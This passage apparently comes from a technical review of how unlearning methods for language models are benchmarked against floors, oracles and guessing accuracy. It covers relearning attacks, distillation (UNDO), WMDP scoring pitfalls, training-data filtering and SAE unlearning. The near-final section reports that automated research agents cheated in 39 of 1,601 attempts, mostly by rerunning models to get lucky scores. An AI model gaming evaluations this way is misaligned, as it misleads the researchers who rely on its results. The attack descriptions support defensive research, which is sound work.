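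The order matters, because swapping P and Q in the first case gives 0.51. Lee and colleagues put the oracle first, which heavily penalises a student for assigning low probability to a word to which the oracle assigns high probability. The FADE score of Cho and colleagues adds the two directions, using whole answers instead of single words.

In the experiment, the sum covered every possible next token, and the training text included both the kept and the removed subject. The converted model therefore had to predict Korean as badly as the oracle, which had never trained on any, and make the same mistakes. The divergence fell almost to zero for both copies.

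With the original model as the floor and the oracle as the ceiling, the converted model's recovered share on outputs is close to 100%. TOFU's p-value and MUSE's privacy-leakage score depend only on a model's output probabilities, so on similar text the converted model should score almost as well as the oracle. This is close to the best case for unlearning by fine-tuning a model's outputs, because an ordinary unlearning method has no oracle to copy and would struggle to get this close.

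### What came back in 500 steps

For the relearning test, Lee and colleagues trained all three models on the removed subject for 500 steps. In the language setting, this was about 8 million tokens of Korean, less than 1% of what the original model had trained on. They tried ten learning rates and measured the models every five steps. At each point, their main curves show the result for the learning rate that had restored the most ability, the one a determined attacker would look for.

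The converted model quickly improved at predicting Korean and at solving multiplication and division problems. The oracle and the fresh copy improved slowly, at about the same pace. The converted model improved faster than both at every learning rate.

The fresh copy had the same teacher as the converted model and ended with nearly the same outputs, but it started from different weights. The converted model's relearning speed must therefore come from something in its starting weights that the copying left in place.

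Knowledge of the removed subject is the obvious explanation for the gap, but the converted model had also had more training overall, which might help it learn anything faster. Teaching all three models a third language that none of them had seen would show how much of the gap is due to the extra training.

The oracle is also needed to interpret the relearning scores. In the discussion under the team's blog post, also called *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the researchers report that even the oracle reached 50% on the removed arithmetic under this attack. A model with no knowledge of the subject can therefore learn enough from the attack to score 50%, so that score alone doesn't prove that a model has hidden knowledge. The relearning score in *OpenUnlearning* includes the retrained model's gain for the same reason.

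### Why equal outputs don't imply equal weights

The distillation objective depends only on the outputs, and many settings of the weights produce the same outputs. Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps and can stop at the first setting that works, which is likely to be close to where it started. That setting can preserve most of what the original model learned about Korean, with a small change that keeps it from affecting the output. Retraining on Korean then only has to undo that change, while the oracle has to learn the language from scratch.

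Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, prove that two models can give identical outputs on all the data and still have different activations. For example, doubling every activation in the second-to-last layer and halving the weights applied to them leaves the outputs unchanged, but it doesn't give the model hidden knowledge. So different activations aren't enough to show that unlearning failed, and researchers need a test such as relearning to find out whether the difference matters.

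Yong and colleagues also ran that test on small image classifiers that had to forget one of ten classes. As a reference, they trained ten models without that class. They then trained each model on five images of the forgotten class until it recognised at least 90% of new images from that class. The similarity score in the table, from 0 to 1, compares a model's activations on the forgotten class with those of the retrained models.

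| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class | Similarity to retrained models | Runs that relearned | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 98.65% | 0.580 | – | – | – |
| Retrained | 0.00% | 0.800 | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 0.00% | 0.603 | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
| SCRUB | 0.00% | 0.517 | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
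| Amnesiac | 0.00% | 0.087 | 0 of 3 | – | – |

SSD's recovered share is 100% on accuracy but only 10% on similarity, and it relearned the class in fewer passes than any retrained model. This agrees with the result of Lee and colleagues, although their converted model matched its oracle much more closely than SSD matched the retrained models.

However, similarity can't replace the relearning test. POUR-D's activations were closer to the retrained models' than SSD's were, yet POUR-D relearned the class faster. Amnesiac was the least similar and never relearned it. Someone who wants the class gone would welcome that resistance, even in a model so unlike a retrained one.

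Relearning speed can mislead too. SCRUB needed only four or five passes to relearn the forgotten class, but afterwards it got every image from the other classes wrong. A model that labelled every image as the forgotten class would produce the same figures. The test therefore has to measure performance on the retained material as well, just as a refusal test has to include harmless requests.

### Distilling an unlearned model

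The fresh copy kept English without picking up Korean. This suggested that developers, who don't have an oracle, could apply an ordinary unlearning method and train a fresh model to copy the result. Lee and colleagues tried this with three unlearning methods. GradDiff lowers the probability of the forget set while training on the retain set, MaxEnt pushes predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities, and RMU pushes the activations on the forget set in a random direction.

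In both settings, the distilled models relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some came close to the oracle. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic. Distillation can't remove an ability that still shows in the teacher's outputs, and the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems. It also solved only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. The MaxEnt teacher solved 1.3% and 80%, respectively.

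Removing the unwanted texts from the distillation data does not always keep the student from learning the unwanted ability, because the student copies the teacher's full probabilities. The blog discussion gives the example of a company with data centres in two places, one of them secret. A harmless sentence about the public site can reveal the secret one, because the teacher gives both places a high probability. In an early test with children's stories, students learned the unwanted ability from filtered text in this way.

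Applying unlearning to the teacher first didn't always work either. In another test with children's stories, the team removed a small teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees, and the student still relearned that ability easily.

### UNDO and the price of robustness

Training a fresh copy is expensive, so the team also developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs). It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation, with the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. Each weight θ becomes:

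θ′ = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N

Here N is a random number, α is the fraction of the old weight to discard, and β sets the size of the noise. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Most of the damage at these settings comes from shrinking the weight. Lee and colleagues found that α mattered much more than β. Training stops when the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained subject, or after one pass through the training data.

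To measure robustness, they use the recovered share, with each score taken after the relearning attack:

robustness = (UNDO − unlearning alone) / (oracle − unlearning alone)

Suppose that after the attack a model with unlearning alone solves 80% of the multiplication and division problems, the UNDO model solves 59% and the oracle solves 50%. UNDO's robustness is then (59 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 70%. Even if its robustness were 100%, the attacker would end up with a model that solves half the problems.

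The oracle is also the reference for comparing compute and labeling. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as the oracle and took 60% to 80% of the compute needed for retraining. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires checking all of it.

The compute figure is a count of training steps, and a distillation step takes more compute than an ordinary one because the teacher also has to process the text. By the usual estimate, that adds about a third if the two models are the same size. With equal batch sizes, 60% to 80% of the steps would then take about 80% to 107% as much compute as retraining, and most of the saving would disappear.

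In the blog discussion, AI safety researcher Fabien Roger called the method "brutally expensive" because even 50% robustness took about 30% of the retraining compute. Roger had hoped for near-perfect robustness at 1%. The researchers replied that no such trade-off between compute and robustness had existed before, and that needing few labels was a large part of the benefit. Roger pointed out that a developer could also use a few labels to train a classifier and let it filter the rest of the data. Comparing the method with a model retrained on data filtered that way would test its advantage more directly than comparing it with a model retrained on perfectly filtered data.

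UNDO may also need less compute relative to retraining than this experiment indicates. Roger had expected full distillation to take about a tenth as much compute as retraining, but the two took about the same amount. One of the researchers suggested that they might have trained the original models and oracles for too short a time. If so, retraining took less compute here than it would for a fully trained model, and every figure expressed as a share of retraining compute is too high.

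### A larger model without an oracle

Lee and colleagues also tested UNDO on Gemma-2-2B with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. They attacked the models with several data mixtures and many learning rates, and reported the strongest attack on each model. UNDO made both MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to relearning, but it lowered scores on MMLU, the general knowledge test, by 4.88% on average. Other methods balanced resistance and general ability about as well, so UNDO lacked the clear lead it had in the two small settings.

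The team blames a lack of training. They repaired the model with 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google had used. That was enough to repair only light damage, so they set α to 0.25. At α = 0.6, which had worked well on the small models, accuracy on MMLU fell from 55% to 25%, the level expected from guessing.

On the small models, repair at α = 0.6 took 20% to 35% of the original training data. If the same proportion applied to Gemma, repair would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what the team used. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that UNDO would recover its lead with that much data.

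This test also had no oracle, because nobody had retrained Gemma-2-2B without the hazardous material. The results show how UNDO compares with other methods, but not how close it came to real removal. The small settings may also make UNDO look more effective than it is, since English and Korean are easy to separate and half of the original model's language data was Korean. Dangerous biology is a much smaller part of a model's training data and overlaps with ordinary biology.

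### Later evidence

*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) reports an even clearer difference between unlearned and retrained models in image classification. The researchers used unlearning to remove the influence of unusual training images, such as atypical pictures of aeroplanes. Afterwards, both the unlearned models and the retrained model recognised about 50% of the removed images. Fine-tuning only on the retained images brought many of the unlearned models back to nearly 100%, while the retrained model stayed at 50%. The unlearned models can't have learned the removed images afresh, because the fine-tuning didn't include them.

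The evidence is weaker for larger language models because it lacks a reference model that never saw the forget set. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) tested relearning on models with 6 and 7 billion parameters. On the 6B model, one version of gradient ascent lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate, and fine-tuning on the forget set brought it back to about 77%. But a model that had never seen those texts would also improve if trained on them. Xu and colleagues define reversible forgetting by a return to the original model's score, so their test can't distinguish recovered knowledge from new learning. They found one case of forgetting that relearning didn't seem to reverse and that left other abilities intact.

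Researchers also disagree about whether robust unlearning has to take a lot of compute. Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, suspects in a later personal account, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, that no low-compute method will survive a strong attacker. Lee thinks a network's knowledge is spread across weights that also serve other functions, so removing it requires seriously damaging the network, though such damage doesn't guarantee removal. Siddiqui and colleagues' results fit this view, since models whose weights had moved further from the original resisted relearning better.

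*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports nearly the opposite. Across 50 unlearning runs on WMDP, knowledge the model forgot before its loss on retained text had risen by 0.1% stayed forgotten after a fine-tuning attack, while knowledge it forgot later usually came back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that CIR alone still let some knowledge return, but adding another training term lowered post-attack accuracy without any distillation.

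These findings conflict less if a method can change the weights a great deal without much harm to the model's general abilities. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that a robust change should be concentrated in the weights that matter for the forget set and should spare those that matter for the retain set. If that works, Lee's pessimism about compute is premature, but methods should still be tested by relearning. A fair test would run the 500-step attack on these methods, which need less compute, in the English and Korean setting, where an oracle already exists.

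## Hazardous knowledge: guessing accuracy and filtered training data as references

Researchers who want to remove dangerous biology knowledge from a large model rarely have an oracle like the one Lee and colleagues trained. Most instead use guessing accuracy, which is 25% on a four-option test, as the ceiling.

### WMDP and the method published with it

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that made this target standard, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *ICCU* (2026), a paper on unlearning through instructions in the prompt. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, at a cost of more than $200,000.

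The questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material, because publishing the dangerous material itself would help attackers. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to release. Two models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, before and after unlearning, which is some evidence that the public questions work as a proxy for dangerous knowledge.

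Each question has four options, labelled A to D, and the model's answer is the letter to which it assigns the highest probability. Li and colleagues infer that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack. They are more cautious about high scores, because a model may have learned the facts and still be unable to combine them into a plan.

Their unlearning method, RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), fine-tunes the model with a loss that has two parts:

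forget = ‖h_new(x) − c · u‖² on hazardous text

retain = ‖h_new(x) − h_old(x)‖² on ordinary text

loss = forget + α · retain

Here h_new(x) is the activation at one layer of the model in training, h_old(x) is the original model's activation on the same text, u is a fixed random direction, and c sets how far to push along u. Hazardous text therefore produces activations that have little to do with its content, and the later layers can't use them. The weight α sets how strongly training protects everything else. An early version, called CUT, pushed along the difference between activations for a prompt describing the model as a novice and one describing it as an expert.

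*Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) reprints RMU's results for Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. RMU lowered the model's biology score from 63.7% to 31.2% and its cybersecurity score from 44.0% to 28.2%, while its score on MMLU, the general knowledge test, dropped by only one point. With guessing accuracy (25%) as the ceiling, RMU closed 84% of the gap in biology and 83% in cybersecurity. The score on MMLU's virology questions fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, so the model also lost harmless knowledge close to the target.

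### What a score of 25% can hide

Guessing earns 25% only if the options contain no clues to the answer. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. Three language models that were given the options without the questions scored between 50% and 55%. All three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions, compared with about 20 expected if each had guessed independently at random.

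A capable model with no dangerous knowledge might therefore score around 50%. A model that scores 25% has lost more than it needed to, because it no longer uses hints that would help even a reader who knows no biology.

O'Brien and colleagues removed the 405 questions and kept the other 868 as a more robust test. But some of the 405 do seem to measure knowledge. Filtering the relevant biology out of a model's training data lowered its accuracy on the 405 from 73% to 49%, compared with a drop from 43% to 35% on the rest. If wording alone gave the answers away, filtering should have made little difference. A model that knows the subject can probably spot the true statement among the options without the question.

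A damaged model can also score 25%. If the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters, a model that always answers "A" scores 25% regardless of what it has learned. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (Farrell, Lau and Conmy, 2024) reports that applying RMU to a small Gemma model raised the share of questions it answered with "A" from 25% to 62%.

A score well below 25% is a warning sign, because avoiding the right answer requires recognising it. On 1,273 questions, a guesser will land between about 22.6% and 27.4% nineteen times in twenty. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers, deliberately avoids those, and guesses on the rest:

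score = 0.25 · (1 − k)

A score of 15% then means that the model knows 40% of the answers. Hidden knowledge can also produce a score of exactly 25%. A model that answers 15% of the questions correctly, avoids the right answer on 45% and guesses on the remaining 40% scores 0.15 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 25%, although it knows 60% of the answers.

As a partial remedy, Farrell and colleagues put the four options in all 24 possible orders and kept only the questions that the original model got right every time. The older of their two Gemma models got 560 questions right in the normal order but only 172 in all 24. This check detects a habit of always choosing the same letter, which would be right in exactly six of the orders, but not a habit of choosing the longest option, which would be right in all 24 or in none.

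### Models that never read the material

*Deep Ignorance* also provides an alternative ceiling. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with the hazardous biology filtered out. The filtered models serve as a ceiling for removing knowledge of a whole subject, as TOFU's retrained model does for removing knowledge of a few invented authors.

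A language model extracted 6,178 technical terms from the research papers in WMDP's biology forget set. The strong filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8% of the main training data. A milder version used a classifier late in training to keep harmless documents that the strong filter would have discarded. All the models had the same design and were trained on 550 billion tokens. MMLU accuracy was 44.9% without filtering and 43.2% with the strong filter.

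The table compares the unfiltered model with the strongly filtered one. For the last row, the researchers computed each answer's probability separately, so the model never saw the options together.

| Biology test | Unfiltered | Filtered | Share of the gap to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 52.8% | 39.9% | 46% |
| Without the 405 shortcut questions | 43.2% | 34.7% | 47% |
| Options not shown together | 36.3% | 24.4% | 105% |

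The same filtered model closes either less than half of the gap or slightly more than all of it, depending on the format. Unfamiliarity with multiple choice doesn't seem to explain the filtered model's lower scores. When O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered and a mildly filtered model on about 99,000 multiple-choice examples, both gained only two points on the robust questions.

If the filtered model's 39.9% is the ceiling on the full test, an unlearned model that scores 25% has recovered 216% of the gap. Recovering that much is a sign of damage, as it was for the unlearned models that undershot MUSE's retrained reference.

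The filtered model is also an imperfect reference for a model that lacks only hazardous knowledge. On labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of those on hazardous topics, but roughly half of everything it flagged was harmless, so the filter also removed some ordinary biology. The keywords came from the same collection of papers that the question writers used, so the filter may cover the test's topics better than the wider subject.

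Filtering outperformed two forms of circuit breaking when O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the models the hazardous knowledge again. Circuit breaking, much like RMU, fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text, though the team did not test RMU itself. On the multiple-choice questions, the circuit-breaking models at first scored slightly closer to 25%, the accuracy of guessing, than the filtered models did. The team then trained all the models further on biology papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted relearning the knowledge for more than ten times as long as the others, so the initial scores had ranked the methods in the wrong order.

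Further training on general encyclopedia text undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores. That text taught no hazardous biology, so the circuit-breaking models must already have had the knowledge.

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biology abstracts and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, whereas models with circuit breaking failed even though the prompt contained the answer. No combination of defences withstood further training and a supplied abstract together. A filtered model is therefore a ceiling for removing stored knowledge, but it is little use as a reference for a model with a search tool. The researchers add that anyone with such a tool could look the material up without the model.

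They also point out that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain.

A developer can achieve more than filtering alone does. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) combined filtering with active suppression during the main training. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in and removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made a sample of the removed documents less probable. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed before it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model.

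| Model with about 1 billion parameters | Medical tokens needed | Relative to filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million | 1.0 |
| Filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million | 1.5 |
| Filtering single words instead of documents | 0.23 million | 2.2 |
| Filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

With filtering alone as the ceiling, suppression would recover far more than 100%. Its advantage over filtering also grew with model size, from three times the filtering figure in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. Before the extra medical training, RMU looked slightly better than suppression, with a larger loss on medical questions. The training reversed that order, and O'Brien and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal with circuit breaking.

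Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's main training data, and predicting medical text is easier to relearn than answering hard questions about it. After a longer attack, the suppressed model still did worse than the filtered one on medical question-and-answer tests, but it no longer had a lead over the model whose training data had single words filtered out.

### SAE-based unlearning judged against RMU

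Farrell and colleagues wanted to know whether SAE features could remove knowledge in a way people can inspect. They looked for features that were often active on hazardous biology papers but rarely on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these features was active, they set it to a fixed negative value. Setting it to zero had no noticeable effect.

In one example, Farrell and colleagues used a feature for evolution and adaptation. The original model gave the right answer to a question about antibiotic resistance with a probability above 0.99. When they held the feature at about −20, the model gave a wrong answer with the same confidence, and its predictions of ordinary web text hardly changed. They say it isn't clear whether confidently choosing one wrong answer is better or worse than guessing.

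In their main comparison, on Gemma-2-2B, Farrell and colleagues changed 10, 20 or 50 SAE features at several strengths and ran RMU with a range of settings. Both methods could lower the biology score by similar amounts. The SAE method did more harm to answers on unrelated subjects such as history and geography, though less to the prediction of web text. They concluded that SAEs or the way of using them would have to improve before SAE-based unlearning was comparable to fine-tuning.

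That conclusion about side effects is fair, because a developer in 2024 who wanted a lower WMDP score could have used RMU, and the SAE method offered no clear advantage over it. Trying several RMU settings also made it less likely that a badly tuned reference skewed the comparison.

But the comparison couldn't show whether either method had removed any knowledge. Farrell and colleagues themselves cite early work in which a simple change to an RMU model's activations restored much of the lost knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi's result suggests the same, since RMU increased by only 50% the small amount of training that a filtered model needed. RMU mostly hides knowledge, so even if the SAE method had matched it on every measure, that wouldn't have shown that the SAE method removed any.

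The SAE method is even easier to undo than RMU because it leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has them can run the model without the intervention. Farrell and colleagues acknowledge this and see a possible use for the method where people can reach the model only through a company's service.

To test whether the features' meaning mattered, they kept the biology features as triggers but pushed the activations in random directions. This worked much worse on Gemma-2-2B. It worked just as well on the older Gemma model, so there the SAE may have served only as a detector for biology, and any large disturbance may have had the same effect. Comparing the SAE method with an ordinary classifier plus a random push would test that. The classifier baseline would also be a more informative reference than RMU for measuring what SAEs contribute.

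Judging by its title, the later paper *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) is more optimistic about the method. Farrell and colleagues had suggested that wider SAEs might help, and *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* (2026) examines that question. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of SAEBench's measures and found two that can get worse as an SAE trains. The audit left out the unlearning measure, the standard score for such work, because it needs chat models, so that measure still needs checking.

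### Prompts and filters that pass for unlearning

Thaker and colleagues asked how well a developer could do on WMDP without changing the model. For the prompting reference, they told the model to answer incorrectly if a question could help someone create a weapon. For the filter, they had Llama-2-7B judge whether each question would suit a general college exam. If it judged that a question would not, they told the main model to give a random incorrect answer. Filtering the output had worked on TOFU, but it was no use on WMDP because the output is a single letter.

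| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched Zephyr-7B | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 40.7% |
| Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 46.1% |
| Input filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 56.6% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |

The simple filter roughly matched SSD, an unlearning method that weakens the weights most important to the forget set, and did far less damage to general knowledge. It fell well short of RMU, the strongest unlearning method on this test.

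The gap had closed by 2026, when *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* described a method that redirects Zephyr-7B's activations at runtime without changing its weights. The model's cybersecurity score fell from 43.10% to 26.47%, which is 92% of the way to guessing, compared with 83% for RMU. MMLU fell by less than one point. By the usual standard, a model that still has all of its original knowledge in its weights has therefore unlearned more than one treated with RMU.

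These results undermine the test, because a score that improves when someone adds an instruction to the prompt can't show that the model has lost the knowledge. Thaker and colleagues' instructions make the problem worse, because a model that followed them perfectly would use its knowledge to avoid the right answers. It would score 0% on the hazardous questions and appear to have overshot the target of guessing accuracy.

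The results from Thaker and colleagues are weaker evidence in favour of filters, because the study assumed users who ask plain questions and don't try to get around the safeguards. Under that assumption, a filter is a sensible reference for a company that keeps its weights private, and an unlearning method that can't beat it isn't worth the fine-tuning. Once the weights are public, anyone can leave the filter out, so only changes to the model itself remain as safeguards.

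### The August 2026 stress test

Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) extended WMDP in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*. They tried several ways of prompting models for the forgotten answers and report the highest score from any of them. They also wrote 100 harmless questions in each field that are closely related to the hazardous ones. The table gives some of the biology results. ELM, NPO and simNPO are other fine-tuning methods for unlearning.

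| Model | Method | Plain score | Best recovery attempt | MMLU | Harmless neighbouring questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Untouched | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| Llama-3-8B | simNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| Zephyr-7B | Untouched | 65.9% | – | 58.7% | 98% |
| Zephyr-7B | RMU | 31.7% | 36.4% | 57.6% | 47% |
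| Zephyr-7B | NPO | 25.3% | 51.7% | 42.3% | 26% |

RMU and simNPO look equally successful on Llama by the plain score, but under pressure the simNPO model answered 60% of the questions correctly and the RMU model 28%. Diamant and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU erases knowledge more robustly.

RMU's damage to Llama suggests another explanation. The model lost a third of its MMLU score and did no better than guessing on harmless questions about neighbouring topics. Its cybersecurity score stayed at about 26% through every recovery attempt, but its MMLU score was 23%. A model that can't answer any questions will score near chance however it is tested. When Diamant and colleagues put sample questions and answers before the harmless biology questions, four of the five unlearned Llama models scored exactly 25 out of 100, which may mean they gave the same letter each time.

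RMU on Zephyr is the better test, because the model kept nearly all of its general knowledge. Its score rose by less than five points when Diamant and colleagues changed only the prompt. This doesn't contradict Glarou and Jaggi, who trained their models further. RMU seems to withstand prompt changes well, but it seems to hold up badly when the model is trained further.

The harmless questions are also flawed, because their options probably give away many of the answers. A language model wrote them to an expert standard, yet the unmodified Llama model got all 100 biology questions right, compared with 75% of MMLU's high-school and college biology questions. The fall to 26% still shows serious damage, but the model may have lost the ability to take the test as much as it lost knowledge of biology.

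The same doubt applies to the recovered scores. Choosing the longest option earns 46% on the WMDP biology questions, so a rise from 25% to about 50% could mean that a model has regained its test-taking skill but none of its dangerous knowledge. The 60% for simNPO is harder to explain that way. Running the same recovery attempts on a filtered model, such as one published by O'Brien and colleagues, would show how high a model can score without the knowledge.

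New methods still aim for guessing accuracy. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reported lower WMDP scores than RMU on two models as evidence of better forgetting, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) presented accuracy near chance as a success. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field up to mid-2026 and found no method that makes a model equivalent to one retrained without the material. They consider such equivalence the minimum defence against misuse of hazardous knowledge.

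## How to choose and report a reference

The right reference depends on the purpose of the comparison. If the purpose is to choose a method for practical use, the reference should be the best method already available. If it is to measure how far a method is from the best possible result, the reference should be the highest score anyone has reached or, better, an oracle that has itself been validated. If it is to judge safety, the reference should be a fixed limit on harm.

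When true labels are scarce, the practical reference is the strong model trained directly on the few available, though this comparison is easy to overlook. Weak-to-strong training usually allows it, because the weak model that produces the training labels has usually been trained on a small set of true ones. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) adds this comparison as an "outperforming ratio", which falls below 1 when direct training does better. In that case the weak-to-strong method isn't worth using, even if it recovers most of the gap to a model trained on plentiful true labels.

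### Matching the comparison

In a practical comparison, the method and the reference should have the same data, information, access to the model and number of settings to try. If a steering vector comes from 144 labelled examples, the LoRA should train on those 144, and whoever writes the prompt should be free to include some of them. Each method should be allowed the same resources but doesn't have to use them all. A prompt that works without examples needs less data, and the comparison should preserve that advantage.

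Information includes anything that reveals what scores well on the test, such as its format or the judge's instructions. Access matters because a developer who rents a model through a text-only service can prompt it but can't steer it.

Burns and colleagues give a good example of matching in their work on reward models, which predict which of two answers people will prefer. They first trained the strong model on the text of the conversations, without the preferences, and this improved what it later learned from weak labels. The same step also improved models trained on true labels, so they retrained the ceiling with it. The recovered share still rose by roughly 10% to 20%. With the old ceiling, part of the rise would have reflected the step's general benefit to models.

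An oracle breaks these rules by design. A paper that uses one should list what the oracle had that the method didn't, and should not present scoring below the oracle as a reason to reject the method.

### What extra tries are worth

Suppose two methods are equally good, and each setting of either one is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that one try scores below v is v, so the chance that n independent tries all score below v is vⁿ. The average of the best score is then:

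expected best of n tries = n / (n + 1)

One try scores 0.5 on average, and the best of nine tries scores 0.9 on average. If the new method gets nine tries and the reference gets one, the new method appears 80% better. With a floor of zero, these averages give a recovered share of 180%.

Real scores are usually closer together. If they follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of nine is about 0.03 above the average. That is still more than FLAS's 0.022 lead over prompting on the larger Gemma model.

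Some of the advantage of trying more settings is real, because a longer search finds better ones. The rest is luck in the scoring, which disappears when the methods are tested on a separate set of questions. Those questions don't make up for tuning the reference with fewer tries.

Automated research makes both problems worse. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, acknowledge that their agents' score in the comparison with human researchers is biased upwards, because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. They also confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, the agents reran the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. To limit the effect, they used a held-out benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, then ran that method through an automated audit that had played no part in the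 choice. Wen and colleagues had allowed their agents unlimited submissions, so the agents could in effect use the test set to choose settings. A cap on submissions helped only when it was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

A single best score doesn't show how much searching went into it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend plotting the expected best score against the number of tries. They estimate it from the runs that researchers have already made:

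expected best of n = sum over observed scores v of v · [P(score ≤ v)ⁿ − P(score < v)ⁿ]

Here P is the fraction of runs at or below a score, or strictly below it. With two runs that scored 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives 0.5 for one try and 0.55 for two. The second figure is below the best observed score of 0.6 because the formula is based on sampling the observed runs with replacement. This makes the curve least reliable near its right-hand end. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) examines the estimator in more detail.

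The curve can show that the better method depends on the budget. Dodge and colleagues tried 50 random settings for each of two text classifiers. The simpler one, logistic regression, had the higher expected score with fewer than ten tries, and a neural network had the higher expected score with more. They also compared ways of reusing a pretrained model. Leaving it frozen was better with between six hours and a day of computing, and fine-tuning it was better with ten days. None of the 50 papers they drew at random from a 2018 conference reported everything they recommend reporting about how the results were obtained.

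Equal numbers of tries don't always mean equal effort. One LoRA run may take as long as testing hundreds of prompts, so matching computing time or working hours can be fairer. The formula also assumes independent random tries, whereas a person or an AI agent learns from each attempt. For that kind of search, a paper should report the hours and computing each side used.

The amount of tuning a method needs is also worth reporting. Robertson and colleagues point out that when a benchmark fixes one layer and strength for every concept, a low score may reflect either a poor steering vector or a poor setting. They therefore count how many tries a search needs to reach 95% of the best score it eventually finds. Using the model's activations to pick promising layers reduced this number by 39.8% on average. Two methods with the same best score can need very different numbers of tries, which would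 matter to a developer with many behaviours to control.

### When the gap is small

The recovered share is the method's gain over the floor divided by the gap between floor and ceiling, so a small gap magnifies every error. Suppose the floor is 0.50, the method scores 0.53 and the ceiling is 0.54, give or take 0.02. The share is 0.03 / 0.04 = 75% with a ceiling of 0.54, but 0.03 / 0.06 = 50% with a ceiling of 0.56 and 0.03 / 0.02 = 150% with a ceiling of 0.52. These measurements are consistent with both a method that achieves half the possible gain and one that exceeds the ceiling.

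For small errors, there is a simple rule. Let S be the recovered share and g the gap. An error of e in one of the three scores shifts the share by about:

- e / g if the error is in the method's score
- S · e / g if it is in the ceiling
- (1 − S) · e / g if it is in the floor

A method close to its ceiling therefore depends heavily on how accurately researchers measured the ceiling, and hardly at all on the floor.

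*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) reports one accuracy as 0.775 ± 0.009 and the corresponding recovered share as 0.421 ± 0.042. The second error is almost five times as large, and it matches the result of dividing 0.009 by the gap of about 0.21 between the floor and the ceiling. That division treats the floor and ceiling as exact, so including their errors would widen the range.

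A better way is to resample the test questions many times, recompute all three scores each time, and report the range of the resulting shares. This accounts for all three models having answered the same questions. It doesn't cover randomness in training, so the researchers also need to train the reference more than once. If the range for the gap includes zero, they should report the scores without the share.

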